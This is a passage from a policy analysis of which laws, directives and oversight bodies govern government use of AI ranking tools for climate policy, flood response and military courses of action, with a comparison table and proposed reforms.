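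The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officials below the chief AI officer cannot make this decision, and the memorandum has no faster procedure for emergencies, so an agency that might need a waiver urgently should draft it in advance. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the Biden administration's rules had the same basic waiver process, but the explicit duty to publish is new.

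M-25-21 was still in force in December 2025, when OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) referred agencies to its requirements. Agencies had until April 2026 to put in place the safeguards for high-impact AI.

### Weapons, and advice about using them

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action.

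The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover ranking tools, so the two are treated very differently. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Since the defense act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration. A commander who begins using a ranking tool in the same emergency needs no waiver, so the notice requirement doesn't apply.

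In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The passages of the order that Basumallik and colleagues quote refer to "AI systems" in general, so the revision could cover advice, though the order doesn't appear to require that.

Section 1533 of the 2026 act comes much closer to covering the commander's tool. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The section requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and documentation, and then to assess every "major" AI system against it. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations, planning or other departmental functions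 (explicitly including strategic planning), and it is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

Maven easily passes the first test because it has over 100,000 users, but a tool that ranks war plans for a general and 30 staff officers fails it, no matter how important the ranking is. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses, may be available to only a few people. They also note that Congress did not set a minimum performance standard or define terms such as "governance structures".

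The Pentagon had to create the team by 1 June 2026 and brief congressional committees within 30 days of doing so. The act doesn't require a public announcement, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the team exists. The framework is due by June 2027 and the assessments by January 2028. If the Pentagon finishes the framework right at its deadline, it will have seven months to assess every major system, and vendors may have replaced many of the models by then.

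### Rules that follow the software

Some rules apply to particular software or agencies, whatever the decision is about. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban would apply to a ranking tool built on one of these models. According to Lawfare, the same act requires each intelligence agency to track the effectiveness and safety of its AI systems, and requires the intelligence community to set testing standards for common uses. The ODNI directive described earlier also covers ranking tools.

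MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new contract terms that require language models to prioritise factual accuracy, acknowledge uncertainty and not manipulate answers in favour of an ideology. Depending on the risk, contracting officials can also ask the vendor about training and evaluations. This would give an auditor a way to get documents the vendor might otherwise refuse to share. The terms are less useful during a crisis, because a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a complaint about an output. Those three weeks are more than half the length of the 38-day campaign in Iran.

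Records law applies to much of the evidence an auditor would need. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how US agencies should decide which inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records, but it sets no standard for the quality of a ranking.

The table applies the main rules to the three tools, assuming that each is used by an official whom the rules could bind.

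| Rules | Minister's climate policies | Flood responses | Commander's courses of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Only if the tool has a listed use, such as setting dispatch priorities | No, if the use is exclusively military |
| Canada's directive | No | No, unless it helps decide a particular client's case | No |
| UK transparency standard | Probably, if the influence is significant | Probably, if the influence is significant | Probably exempt |
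| M-25-21, high-impact rules | Possibly, if the ranking is a principal basis | Yes, if the ranking is a principal basis | No, if the tool is part of a national security system |
| Directive 3000.09, before any 2026 revision | No | No | No, unless the tool is part of a weapon |
| Section 1533 | No | Only for a major Pentagon system | Yes, if the system counts as major |

The complaint about a gap in the rules is therefore most accurate for the minister. A government that uses a ranking tool to help choose a national climate policy can face fewer AI-specific rules than one that uses AI to assess a single visa application. For the commander, the 2026 act has narrowed the gap in law, except for small systems, but not yet in practice.

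### Who can examine a tool anyway?

An oversight body can ask how a department reached a decision even if no law mentions AI. National audit offices can usually examine any spending programme, including the software behind it. In the UK, the National Audit Office has wide rights to see documents, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. It could report that nobody had tested a ranking tool, or that the tool's weights didn't match the minister's stated policy, but not that the minister ought to care more about emissions.

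US inspectors general work inside agencies and can normally see all of those agencies' records. The secretary of defense can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general that requires access to sensitive operational plans, but Congress must then be notified. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

Legislatures can call witnesses, demand documents and withhold money. They can also press for information that no law requires anyone to publish. In March 2026, for example, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for a committee on advanced AI, as Basumallik and colleagues report. But vendors hold much of the evidence, and it may have become harder to get. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Trump has directed federal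 contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work and to deal with them jointly.

Courts can review a decision only when someone with standing sues, and they generally consider whether it was lawful and rational, not whether it was the best one. A lawsuit can still expose a bad ranking before a judge rules on it. In the West Coast rail case, officials found the errors in the loan calculations while preparing the government's defence against Virgin's lawsuit. A losing bidder has the money and the motive to sue, but the people of a flooded town may have neither. Judges are also often reluctant to review military decisions.

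A public inquiry usually has the strongest powers but starts after the harm has occurred. Statutory inquiries in Britain can compel people to hand over evidence. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the Covid-19 inquiry Boris Johnson's unredacted messages and notebooks, and lost. An inquiry into a decision that used an AI-generated ranking could presumably demand the prompts and outputs, provided someone had kept them.

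### Secrets, good and bad

Governments have good reason to keep some rankings secret. An enemy who knew a targeting tool's weights could predict its choices or plant false evidence to change them. This risk justifies restricting the results to auditors with security clearance, but not skipping the audit.

Advice to ministers is kept confidential because officials may stop giving frank warnings if they expect to read them in a newspaper, and because ministers need to consider unpopular options without announcing them. British freedom of information law therefore lets departments withhold material about policy formulation, subject to a public interest test. These reasons are persuasive for withholding the list of options while the decision is pending, but much weaker for withholding an AI tool's test results. A department could publish, for example, that its tool put a clearly bad option first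 in 12 of 60 test cases without revealing anything a minister had considered.

Vendors argue that their models and data are valuable trade secrets and that publication would help competitors. An auditor can often sign a confidentiality agreement, and can test a tool's behaviour without seeing its code. Under M-25-21, agencies that lack access are expected to test behaviour in this way, either by sending the system queries themselves or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the test cases. A department has the most power to insist on access before it signs the contract.

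### Proposals, and the case for speed

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports decisions to use force. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended force, and operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The Pentagon would keep logs and the model's reasoning, and would conduct legal reviews of these tools as a "means or method of warfare", as countries commonly do for new weapons.

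They also recommend more research on reliability and security, standards for buying the tools, and training for commanders, operators and technical staff. They want more testing to start before the section 1533 framework is ready. The purchasing standards could require vendors to declare which parts of a system nobody can interpret, which would be useful for commanders to know.

A bill in Congress contains a similar idea. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a May 2026 subcommittee proposal to update the Pentagon's policies on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. This wording would plainly include ranked courses of action, and it avoids the argument over what counts as a principal basis. The updated policies would have to cover testing, human involvement and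 auditability. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. Basumallik and colleagues describe a Senate version with more detailed requirements for autonomous weapons, and the final act may differ from both.

The main objection to these rules is that they would slow down useful tools. A Pentagon strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Tony Blair's institute makes a similar argument for civilian government, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). It says governments should build AI into their central machinery and use it to test the likely consequences of policies, while leaving decisions to people. Blair warns that countries that fail to absorb a major new technology suffer compounding disadvantages.

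The objection is strongest against reviewing every target at every stage. In the Iran campaign, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. If software had proposed all of them and somebody had spent ten minutes on each target at each of the six steps of the targeting process, the reviews would have taken about 340 hours a day, which would require about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. It would take more people if the software also proposed targets that nobody struck. A military with 100,000 users of the system could find the staff. The delay is harder to avoid, because six ten-minute reviews in a row take an hour, and a moving target may be gone by then.

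This argument applies much less to tests before deployment, logs and a named person who is accountable, since none of these has to add time during a crisis. The House proposal also calls for "rapid revalidation", which would let the Pentagon recheck a changed system quickly. Blair's institute itself wants governments to keep a record of their decisions and the lessons from them, which is much the same record an auditor would want.

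Rules can also become outdated as quickly as the tools they govern. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules for autonomous weapons into law, it could set those rules to expire after one or two years. Legislators could do the same for ranking tools, and would then have to review what the rules had caught and what they had delayed before renewing them.
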